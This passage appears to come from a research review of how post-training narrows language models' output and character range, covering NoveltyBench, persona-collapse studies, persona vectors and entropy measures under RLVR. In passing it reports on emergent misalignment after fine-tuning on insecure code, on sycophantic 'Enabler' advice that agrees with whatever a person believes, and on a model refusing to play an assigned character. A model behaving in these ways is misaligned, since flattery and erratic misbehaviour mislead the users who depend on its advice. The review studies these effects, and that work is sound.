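All 20 models had been through post-training, so the scores can't show whether the larger models were already less varied before it or lost more variety during it. Springer and colleagues' results on stories suggest that larger models lose more variety in post-training, since the larger base models wrote more varied stories.

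For the human comparison, eight of the developers answered each of the 100 hand-written prompts. The models' answers were significantly less varied. When asked for the best car, the eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sampled answers. When asked for a Fields Medal winner, the people named seven different mathematicians, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five.

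The developers then tried to close the gap by prompting GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro differently. Rewording the request or telling the model to be creative helped only a little. When shown its earlier answers and asked for a different one, each model produced roughly as many distinct answers as the human writers, which it didn't do by default.

### How things stand in 2026

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest table of NoveltyBench scores. It adds utility scores for several models, including Qwen3 235B (3.89), Llama 4 Maverick (3.24) and Gemma 3 27B (2.26). Gemma 3 scored far below the Gemma 2 model of the same size, while Qwen3 scored above the older Qwen2.5 72B (3.09), so the families show no common trend. The table also lists GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but without NoveltyBench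 scores.

Schapiro and colleagues also compared utility with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The correlation was −0.32, which could easily be due to chance with 24 models. The correlation was −0.59 for embedding diversity on Jiang and colleagues' requests. The difference may be partly because utility increases with quality, which tends to favour the more capable models.

NoveltyBench therefore doesn't yet show whether the leading models of the past year are more varied than their predecessors. Anyone with access to them could test this with the version in the UK government's Inspect Evals collection. Embedding measures give some more recent evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write metaphors, and the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was 0.805. That is close to what Jiang and colleagues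 found for older models, though the metaphor task is narrower.

Researchers have also used the benchmark to test methods for making models' answers more varied. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports a 28 per cent rise in GPT-4o mini's distinct score from a method that wraps around the already trained model. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) applies the benchmark to diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The usual token entropy is hard to apply to such models, but counting distinct answers requires only the finished text. The diffusion test used only 500 of the 1,000 ChatGPT prompts, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

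### The Artificial Hivemind study

NoveltyBench scores each model separately, while Jiang and colleagues also compared models with one another. They used GPT-4o to pick out the requests with many acceptable answers from 37,426 that people had sent to GPT-4. The resulting set, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests. About 58 per cent ask for creative content and 15 per cent for brainstorming, and a request can belong to more than one category.

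Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, not far below the similarity between responses from a single model. DeepSeek-V3 was about as similar to GPT-4o (0.81) as to one of Alibaba's Qwen models (0.82). Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

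They also pooled the 25 models' answers to each request, 50 from each model, and picked the 50 that were most alike. If every model had its own way of answering, those 50 would all come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so eight models is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody has run the same test on answers written by 25 independent people.

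Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the similarity scores also applies to comparisons between models, because answers to the same request that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models therefore score about the same as two answers with different ideas typically do, while the most similar pairs score clearly higher. Jiang and colleagues describe their comparison with unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

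Counting ideas gives firmer evidence of overlap. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, and found a river in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The models therefore agreed on one image more than the two clusters suggest, although many other images appeared rarely. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 models.

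### Why one model's token entropy can't show similarity between models

Token entropy is calculated from one model's probabilities, so it doesn't measure how similar two models are. That similarity depends on whether both models put their probability on the same answers, such as the same cities when recommending a holiday destination.

| | Model A | Model B | Entropy of each | Entropy of pooled answers |
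|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two cities | Lisbon or Rome | Lisbon or Rome | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Different pairs of cities | Lisbon or Rome | Oslo or Athens | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One city each | Always Lisbon | Always Rome | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The models' own entropies are the same in the first two rows, but the models overlap fully in the first and not at all in the second. If training moved the models from the third row to the first, each model's entropy would rise from 0 to 1 bit while the difference between them disappeared.

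The formula for characters applies here if C is the model that wrote the answer. The pooled entropy is the average entropy within a model plus the information an answer carries about which model wrote it. The second term can't be calculated from any single model's probabilities. For 25 equally represented models it can be as large as log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits, so 25 models that each always give one answer could still give users 25 different answers.

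*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) adapted four NoveltyBench tasks for pairs of models. Both models brainstormed, and each then wrote a final answer from the combined ideas. Novelty was lower when the two models had similar internal representations.

Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, then measured the variety of their answers by effective rank, a relative of the Vendi score. Effective rank rose by 66 per cent within models and by 175 per cent for the pooled answers. But when a language model labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Much of the gain in effective rank may therefore have come from how the models expressed their ideas.

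### What a human baseline adds

A comparison with the base model shows what training changed, but not how much variety a request should produce. Almost everyone completes "as busy as a" with "bee", so a model that always does so isn't unusually narrow. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that favours rivers may be copying human habits accurately. Human answers can show how much variety to expect, and collecting them doesn't require access to a base model, which companies often keep private.

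Human answers are the wrong standard where a correct distribution exists. Rolls of a fair 20-sided die average 10.5, but the eight NoveltyBench writers' imagined rolls averaged 15.4 and five rolls sampled from GPT-4o averaged 15.2. The people used a wider range of numbers than the model, but both averages were far from a fair die's.

Group comparisons can also mislead, because eight people answering once each are not like one model answering eight times. Each person would probably name the same favourite car every time, so most of the variety lies between people. NoveltyBench also notes that one person tends to repeat an answer that would vary across a population. A model that always recommends the same car is about as varied as one consistent adviser, but far less varied than the people it might replace. The group is the right comparison when millions of users get their advice from one model,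 but to judge whether a model is unusually repetitive for an individual, it should be compared with one person asked repeatedly.

The opposite mistake is to compare single answers and conclude that a model is varied. The Divergent Association Task, a psychological test, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Schapiro and colleagues gave it to 55 models. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 91.7 against a human average of 78.4, but it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers.

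They also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same test. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of distinct words in 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. Instruction tuning moved the models' single answers from slightly below the human average to above it, but the repeated samples show that the models had narrowed.

*AlienBench* (2026) has the same limitation. It scores how far a model's descriptions of alien creatures depart from life on Earth, so a model that described the same strange creature every time could still score well. All ten models scored between 3.28 and 6.55, against a human average of 1.93, but the people wrote less than the models, and the developers warn against treating the human sample as a final baseline.

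Novelty scores also depend on the reference group. *GENIE* (2026) measures how much a story differs from a stated population of stories, and scores features such as plot, setting and style separately. This can reveal an ordinary plot in an unusual setting, which one overall score would hide. In its main test, the population was 3,404 stories by 21 language models, so a high score means that a story is unlike what other models write, though human authors might often use the same plot.

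Good human samples are also hard to collect. The human answers in NoveltyBench came from eight colleagues who knew the project and may have tried harder to be original than ordinary users would. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. A few short answers also give little information about the range of human characters, and large personality surveys are a better reference for that.

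## Measuring the range of characters

Default characters and character range need separate tests, because a model with only one default character may still play many others well when asked. Default characters can be measured by counting the different characters a model produces when the prompt doesn't specify a speaker. Range can be measured by assigning the model many different characters and comparing how much its answers differ. Average token entropy can't replace either test, because differences in character barely affect it.

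### Counting default characters

The procedure is much like the one for semantic entropy, but it groups texts by speaker instead of meaning. Researchers sample perhaps 50 continuations of each of several prompts that leave the speaker open, such as an unsigned forum post that breaks off halfway. A classifier labels the speaker that each text implies, and the entropy of the labels gives an effective number of characters.

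In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) borrowed "implied author", literary theory's term for the author a text suggests, who may be quite unlike the real one. Hamilton studied 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models and concluded that successive versions of GPT-3 were becoming less able to write from many perspectives.

Springer and colleagues offer three ready-made, nested sets of categories. The sets come from SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories by GPT-4o mini, each labeled with the kind of person it suggests.

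| Set | Some of the characters it adds | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | an innocent author, a hopeless romantic, a father, the everyman | 3.0 bits |
| 12 characters | a philosopher, an explorer, a pedant | 3.58 bits |
| 23 characters | a child, a poet, a jester, someone cruel | 4.52 bits |

They used the sets to test how much a model's default characters depend on its post-training data. For each set, they picked about 200,000 stories in which every character was equally common, fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on them, and had a judge label the stories the model then wrote. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the entropy of the labels followed that of the training stories, so models trained on fewer characters also wrote about fewer.

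With another method, annotation-anchored training, the variety of characters was nearly the same whichever set the fine-tuning used. The model learns during pretraining to write short tags, such as a topic or a place, before the text. Fine-tuning then updates the model on the text but hardly at all on the tags, so what it writes about changes little.

The figures from before and after post-training cover stories in general, not these characters. Averaged over eight story attributes, entropy was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after the anchored version. If these are bits, the effective number of labels per attribute fell from about 380 to 120 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 315 with anchoring. Only one of the eight attributes, the main character's name, describes a character, and none describes who seems to be telling the story.

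A model can also be much narrower than its training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, including names, places and professions. In the post-training data for Olmo 3, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9 per cent) contained any of them. Counting words needs no classifier, but it only catches repetition that someone has already noticed, and it doesn't separate characters from settings.

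### How labels and categories bias the result

Random mistakes by the classifier make a narrow model look more varied. Suppose a model always writes as the same character, and the classifier mislabels 20 per cent of its texts, spread evenly over the other 22 categories. The entropy of the labels is then 1.6 bits, equivalent to using about three characters equally. The same mistakes don't change the score of a model that uses all 23 characters equally, so a collapse from 23 characters to one would look like a collapse from 23 to three.

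Classifier mistakes that favour one character make the range look narrower than it is. If the classifier labels half of all texts "the everyman" whatever their actual character, 23 equally common characters score only 3.1 bits, equivalent to about nine equally common characters.

The choice of judge can even reverse the result. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to people asking for advice into five characters. The Healer comforts and the Stoic challenges, and both encourage people to think for themselves. The Enabler comforts by agreeing with whatever the person believes, the Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward, and the Technician gives neutral, practical help.

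They took replies to 1,652 situations from four stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and had three language models label them. According to GPT-5.4-nano, the base model was a Healer 26.9 per cent of the time, a Stoic 0.8, a Technician 21.8, an Enabler 40.8 and a Doomer 9.7. The entropy is 0.35 + 0.04 + 0.33 + 0.37 + 0.23 = 1.32 nats, which gives an effective number of 3.7. These are the effective numbers for each stage and judge:

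| | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.73 | 2.48 | 2.72 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| After preference training | 2.10 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| After RLVR | 2.33 | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| Human replies | 4.08 | 4.47 | 4.70 |

With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, post-training removed more than a third of the base model's variety. With either of the others, it added some.

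The Healer's share of replies rose under all three labelling models, from 26.9 to 74.0 per cent, from 4.4 to 37.2 and from 5.5 to 40.3. But Gemma and Qwen had labelled most of the base model's replies Enabler, so for these two the shift to Healer spread the replies more evenly between the two categories and raised the entropy.

The disagreement goes away if we merge categories. If Healer and Enabler both count as comforting, and Stoic and Doomer both count as challenging, three categories are left, and the effective number falls with every judge (from 2.3 to 1.5, from 2.0 to 1.7 and from 2.2 to 1.7). The judges seem to disagree mainly about what counts as good comfort. But anyone who picks categories after seeing the results can get almost any answer. Fixing the categories first and reporting results from at least two judges is safer.

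Part of the change may come from the prompts, since the base model received a plain question-and-answer layout and the later versions received a chat template. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) probes base models with sentence openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". A judge assigns each speaker to a single category from a fixed list that includes mental health and coaching. Having post-trained models complete the same openings without a template would make the comparison fairer. But people who talk about their jobs are only some of the speakers a base model can imitate.

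Leading assistants have a narrower range of characters than Olmo. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025, with human replies to 1,280 situations. GPT-5.4-nano, used as the judge, classified 91.3 to 99.8 per cent of each model's replies as Healer. The models' effective numbers were 1.01 to 1.45, against 3.87 for people. With other judges the size of the gap differed, but the models were still narrower than people.

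A higher effective number isn't always better. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on human replies, its effective number rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, but raters preferred the original model's advice about three quarters of the time. When the human reply was Stoic, 57 to 68 per cent of the fine-tuned models' replies were Doomer.

### Assigning many characters

A simple test of character range is whether a classifier can tell which character the model was playing. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used 145,090 posts and comments by language models with assigned characters, and trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters to recognise 43 of the characters. The classifier was right 50.8 per cent of the time on Gemma's texts, compared with 2.3 per cent for guessing. It also did far better than chance on every other model,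 though it was least accurate on Qwen.

If the 43 characters are equally common, this accuracy also implies, by Fano's inequality, that one of Gemma's texts carries at least 1.8 of the 5.4 bits needed to identify the character. Some of that information may be about subject matter, since a nurse who writes about hospitals is easy to recognise even if she sounds like everyone else.

Characters can be easy to tell apart without varying as people do. To test for this in *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 characters, each with 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics and personality. The models answered a standard personality questionnaire as each character, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. The answers of 2,058 real people served as the reference. Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and the test compares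 the cloud of points from the characters with the cloud from real people in three ways.

Coverage measures how much of the human distribution the model's characters reach. Each person is the centre of a sphere just large enough to touch that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, and coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one of the model's characters. For example, if five people sit on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and k is 1, every sphere has a radius of 1. Model characters at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 fall inside the spheres around 2, 3 and 4, so coverage is 0.6.

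Uniformity measures whether the characters spread out or bunch together. It compares two sums of distances:

H = U / (U + W)

U is the sum of the distances from randomly chosen positions to the nearest character, and W is the sum of the distances from the same number of characters to their nearest neighbours. For points scattered at random, H is about 0.5. If the characters form tight clusters, most random positions are far from any character and H approaches 1. If they form an evenly spaced grid, H falls towards 0.

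Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. For each character, it uses the distances r to the k nearest neighbours:

complexity = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ)

The average includes only the neighbours closer than the k-th. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the estimated dimension is 6.1. It is high because a point's nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away in a space with many directions. With neighbours at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the estimate is about 1, as it would be for points along a line.

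| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Answer options in use (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

Qwen3-4B would rank first on coverage alone, but its complexity is half the human value, so its characters differ from one another in fewer ways than people do. Widening a sphere by 10 per cent should take in about four times as many people but only twice as many of Qwen3-4B's characters. Its coverage can still be high because a thin sheet of points can pass through most of the human spheres without filling any of them.

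MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, has the highest complexity and is close to people on uniformity, but it covers only 6 per cent of the human spheres. It hardly followed its instructions, as the correlation between the trait levels it was given and its answers was 0.41, against 0.80 or more for the other models. When it introduced the same character in three separate texts, they differed almost as much as texts by different characters. A model that picked its answers at random would probably get a similar profile, with high complexity, a uniformity near 0.5 and almost no coverage.

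Models that follow instructions closely can exaggerate the traits they are assigned. Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.94 between assigned and expressed traits, but its characters with a high level of a trait scored 13.7 standard deviations above those with a low level. Differences between human groups are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. The human groups weren't chosen for having extreme personalities, so this comparison overstates the problem, but a gap of 13.7 still looks like caricature.

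The ranking also depends on the questions. CoSER-Llama-8B, which had extra training on characters from literature, chose the neutral answer to 83.7 per cent of the personality statements, but it used more of the scale than any other model on 131 moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, and all 1,144 of its characters agreed on 17 of the dilemmas.

In free-text introductions written in character, the models mentioned their gender 89 per cent of the time and their country 86 per cent, but their social class only 23 per cent. One model, HER-32B, refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness on the grounds that the combination was contradictory. Refusals like this should be counted separately, because a measure of spread includes only the characters that were played.

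The human reference is also limited because all the people were from the United States, while the characters came from several countries and had randomly combined attributes. A model that played these characters perfectly might therefore not reproduce the cloud of human answers. But when Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B profiles of the 2,058 people themselves, its answers still split into separate clusters. Adding more characters also made little difference.

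### Before and after post-training

Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show how much range post-training removed. A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to play someone, and its failures would look like a lack of range. The researchers could only measure the effect of further role-play training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B into CoSER-Llama-8B cut its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Similar fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.38. Reinforcement learning also raised complexity from 4.6 to 6.8, so the characters became more varied but less like people.

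Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared base and instruction-tuned models. They described characters in increasing detail and asked each one the same questions. They then averaged the network's final-layer activations (the numbers that layer computes while producing each token) to get one vector per character, and measured the average distance between the vectors.

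| | Age and gender only | Three more attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |

The paper concludes that alignment makes the collapse worse. The percentage of separation lost rises with instruction tuning, from about 35 to 59 for Qwen 72B, but mostly because the characters start much further apart in the instruction-tuned models. With the most detailed descriptions, the distances are about the same as in the base models or a little larger. The result shows that instruction-tuned models lose more separation as descriptions get longer, not that they have less range than base models.

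Their behavioural test is better evidence of a loss. They checked whether groups of people who disagree strongly also disagree when a model plays them. The correlation between human and model disagreement was lower after instruction tuning in five of six comparisons and unchanged in the sixth. For Qwen 72B on political opinions, it fell from 0.14 to −0.12. But the base models' correlations were also weak, at most 0.30, so there was little correlation to lose.

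Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over the good of the group. The questions were about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. At each checkpoint, they tested which side the model took by default and whether it could take either side when told to.

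With supervised fine-tuning, models were choosing the trained side by default on almost every new question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to take the other side on request declined more gradually, and it lasted longer in free-form answers than in multiple choice. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option when asked could still argue for it in free-form answers, though this ability also declined with more training.

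When a model failed to take the other side, it usually couldn't recognise which answer belonged to that side either. Dierking and colleagues then gave the models a little training, only in recognising which answer fitted which view. This restored much of the lost ability to take the other side and left the default mostly unchanged. However, the original training was deliberately one-sided, and two answers to a cultural question represent much less than a whole character.

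There is less evidence about RLVR in particular. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that RLVR makes a model's results on mathematics problems depend less on the character it is playing, but can also make the model worse at staying in character. Solving an equation leaves little room for personality, so the loss might be smaller in conversation or fiction.

Post-training also sets the default assistant apart from other characters in token entropy. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B read text that it had written earlier as various characters. Its next-token entropy was lowest when it wrote and read as its default assistant character, slightly higher when it did both as the same non-default character, and higher again when the characters didn't match. Token entropies from two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if both models have the same character instruction.

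### Character traits inside the network

Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a model has lost a character or only stopped using it. Persona vectors, which are directions in the network's activations associated with traits such as rudeness, offer another kind of evidence.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For each trait, they had the model write as a character with the trait and as one without it. A judge discarded texts that were incoherent or didn't show the intended behaviour. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of remaining texts. Adding a scaled copy of it while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and the judge scores the change on a 100-point scale.

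They did this at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, when the model could only just write coherently. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form. Even so, vectors from pretraining steered the model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. Preference training weakened their effect most, and RLVR reduced it only slightly further. The results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, except that early vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training.

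This suggests that post-training mostly weakens these traits without erasing them. The evidence is weaker for whole characters, because pushing a model towards rudeness doesn't show that it can write as a particular rude person, and four traits are a small sample. The push also doesn't come from a prompt, so a user who can only write prompts might not be able to produce the same effect.

The advice experiments suggest something similar. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Olmo's activations, taken before it replied, to predict which approach suited the situation. The classifier identified 75 per cent of the cases that called for a constructive challenge, but Olmo took that approach in only 5 per cent of them. A classifier that saw only the input embeddings did nearly as well overall, so some of this information may be in the words of the question.

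The model used more of its range when the prompt described the approach a person had taken. In situations that called for a challenge, 64 ordinary replies included at least one Stoic reply 20.8 per cent of the time. With the description, this rose to 45.5 per cent, so the model still gave no Stoic reply in more than half of the situations.

### When fine-tuning blurs characters

Some fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions. Each model played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about moral values, ten times per question.

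The models' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after fine-tuning on the secure code and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on the insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. Across four model families, a measure of how closely repeated answers agreed fell by 75 per cent after fine-tuning on the insecure code and by 60 per cent after the secure code. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning itself, not from harmful content. General knowledge scores didn't fall detectably, so the models hadn't become worse at everything.

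The characters' average answers moved 70 per cent further apart after the model was trained on insecure code, because it swung between extremes more often. Measured by spread alone, this would have counted as an improvement.

The vectors inside the network give a different picture. Costa and Vicente gave the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 a thousand character descriptions and calculated the effective number of directions in which its activations varied:

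PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If four directions have equal variation, PR is 4. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, PR is 1.9. In the last layer, PR was 10.5 per cent lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than before, about 7 percentage points more than the change after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two changes differed by only half a percentage point. This is weak evidence of lost range, because each condition had only one model and both fine-tuned copies had lost about half of their coherence score on open-ended questions.

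The persona-vector results don't contradict these findings, because they show whether a single trait still responds to a push, while these findings concern whether a hundred characters stay distinct and consistent. The training also differs, since ordinary post-training uses a wide mix of tasks and Costa and Vicente used narrow sets of code. A model could keep all of its traits but combine them badly, so that its nurse sounds like its teenager on one attempt and like its tax collector on the next. To catch this kind of damage, a test of character range has to ask the same character the same question several times and compare the variation within characters with the variation between them.

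## Separating the removal of errors from the loss of good answers

Most of the measures so far count a model's wrong answers as part of its variety. A model that stops making mistakes therefore tends to score lower on all of them, even if it can still produce every good answer it could before. The effect can be large, because there are usually many more ways to get a question wrong than to get it right.

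### Fewer mistakes can look like narrowing

Suppose a model can use two strategies for an algebra problem and can word each in two ways. Before training, it is right half the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over 16 texts. After training, it is right every time, and it either keeps both strategies or uses only one, which it words in four ways.

| | Before training | After, both strategies kept | After, one strategy lost |
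|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertainty over right or wrong | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Contribution of right answers | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Contribution of wrong answers | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Response entropy | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective number of strategies in right answers | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Response entropy halves in both cases, but the model has lost a way of solving the problem in only one of them.

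Embedding distance has the same weakness. Suppose two right answers are 0.1 apart on average, and any pair that includes a wrong answer is 0.5 apart. If half the answers are right before training, the average distance is 0.4. Once every answer is right it falls to 0.1, although the right answers are no closer together than before.

The correction is to measure variety only among the right answers, or among acceptable ones where no single answer is right. Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance for Olmo 3 both across all answers and across only the right ones. This method needs a reliable check of each answer and the same number of right answers from each checkpoint, since a small sample understates variety.

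### Splitting entropy by outcome and strategy

Yu and colleagues apply this correction to response entropy, using the chain rule with the outcome (right or wrong) in place of meaning. If p is the chance of a right answer, then

H(Y) = H(right or wrong) + p × H(Y | right) + (1 − p) × H(Y | wrong)

These are the three contributions in the table above. They then separate the right answers with sound reasoning from those reached through a mistake, and group the sound ones by strategy. They think training should preserve the variety of strategies among sound solutions. Losing the other variety may do no harm, since it comes from errors, flawed reasoning and alternative wordings.

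Retention, the measure of this loss, is the effective number of strategies after training divided by the number before. Suppose a model used three strategies in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its sound solutions, and after training uses them in 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The effective number falls from 2.80 to 1.85, so retention is 66 per cent, although all three strategies still occur.

The average token entropy that engineers log during training splits more simply. It is the average for right answers times p, the share of answers that are right, plus the average for wrong answers times 1 − p. Suppose right answers average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.3. If a model goes from 50 to 90 per cent right, the overall average falls from 0.25 to 0.21, even if the model writes each kind of answer exactly as before. The formula holds when entropy is averaged within each answer and then across answers,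 but not when the tokens from all answers are pooled into one average.

### Six training methods compared

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six versions of RLVR. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both by Cui and colleagues, restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. The accuracy figures below are for single answers to the 500 competition problems in MATH500.

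| | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B retention | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
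| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Every method lost some variety of strategy, between 0.1 and 16 per cent. Token entropy did not predict accuracy. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov finished with the highest accuracy and one of the lowest entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. On the larger model, KL-Cov had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks. Some of this change in ranking may be noise, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

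Retention tracked pass@64 more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the six 3B models and 1.0 for the five 7B models with a score. Yu and colleagues call this exploratory, which seems right for so few models. Apart from GTPO, the trained models of each size were within about 2.5 points of one another on pass@64.

They also compared token entropy in successful and failed attempts, and it was higher in failed attempts in all 12 comparisons. Part of that could come from difficulty, since a model fails more on hard problems and may be less certain there whatever the outcome. They therefore repeated the test on the 40 to 57 problems for which a model had at least eight attempts of each kind. Failed attempts still had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and the difference was statistically clear for all but the two GTPO models. So some of the fall in token entropy during a successful training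 run should come from the model failing less often.

Yu and colleagues also tested Cui and colleagues' formula, in which entropy falls when training raises the scores of already likely tokens. Between successive checkpoints, the formula gave the right direction for the change in entropy in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 13 per cent in its size. This is a much closer match than the near-zero correlations Hao and colleagues found for individual tokens. But Yu and colleagues put the measured score changes into the formula, so the match mostly confirms the mathematics and doesn't explain why training changed the scores.

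In one run, the 7B model with Clip-Cov collapsed to an accuracy of 0.2 per cent within 400 steps, as its answers grew to the maximum length and stopped including a final result in the required format. The table gives its scores from before the collapse.

Yu and colleagues ran each method only once, on one model family. A language model judged whether the reasoning was sound. The strategy groups passed a human audit but cover a restricted set of prompts. The study did not measure the variety of wording within a strategy, so we can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from wording. A second run of each method could easily change their ranking, but probably not the finding that GTPO kept more than 80 per cent of its strategies with almost no token entropy.

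### Counting distinct valid answers

Programs suit this kind of measurement because a computer can run them to check whether they work and whether two of them do the same thing. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task gives an input format, such as lists of four numbers, and asks for any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on every test, even if their code differs.

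They sampled 32 programs per task and defined effective semantic diversity as the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32. For stories, they had a language model rate quality and similarity. The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and how different they are.

On raw measures, such as distance between embeddings, models trained on preferences or by reinforcement learning looked less varied than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. On effective diversity they looked more varied, for both programs and stories. These are the scores, out of 100, for the stories of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 family with a plain prompt:

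| | Quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
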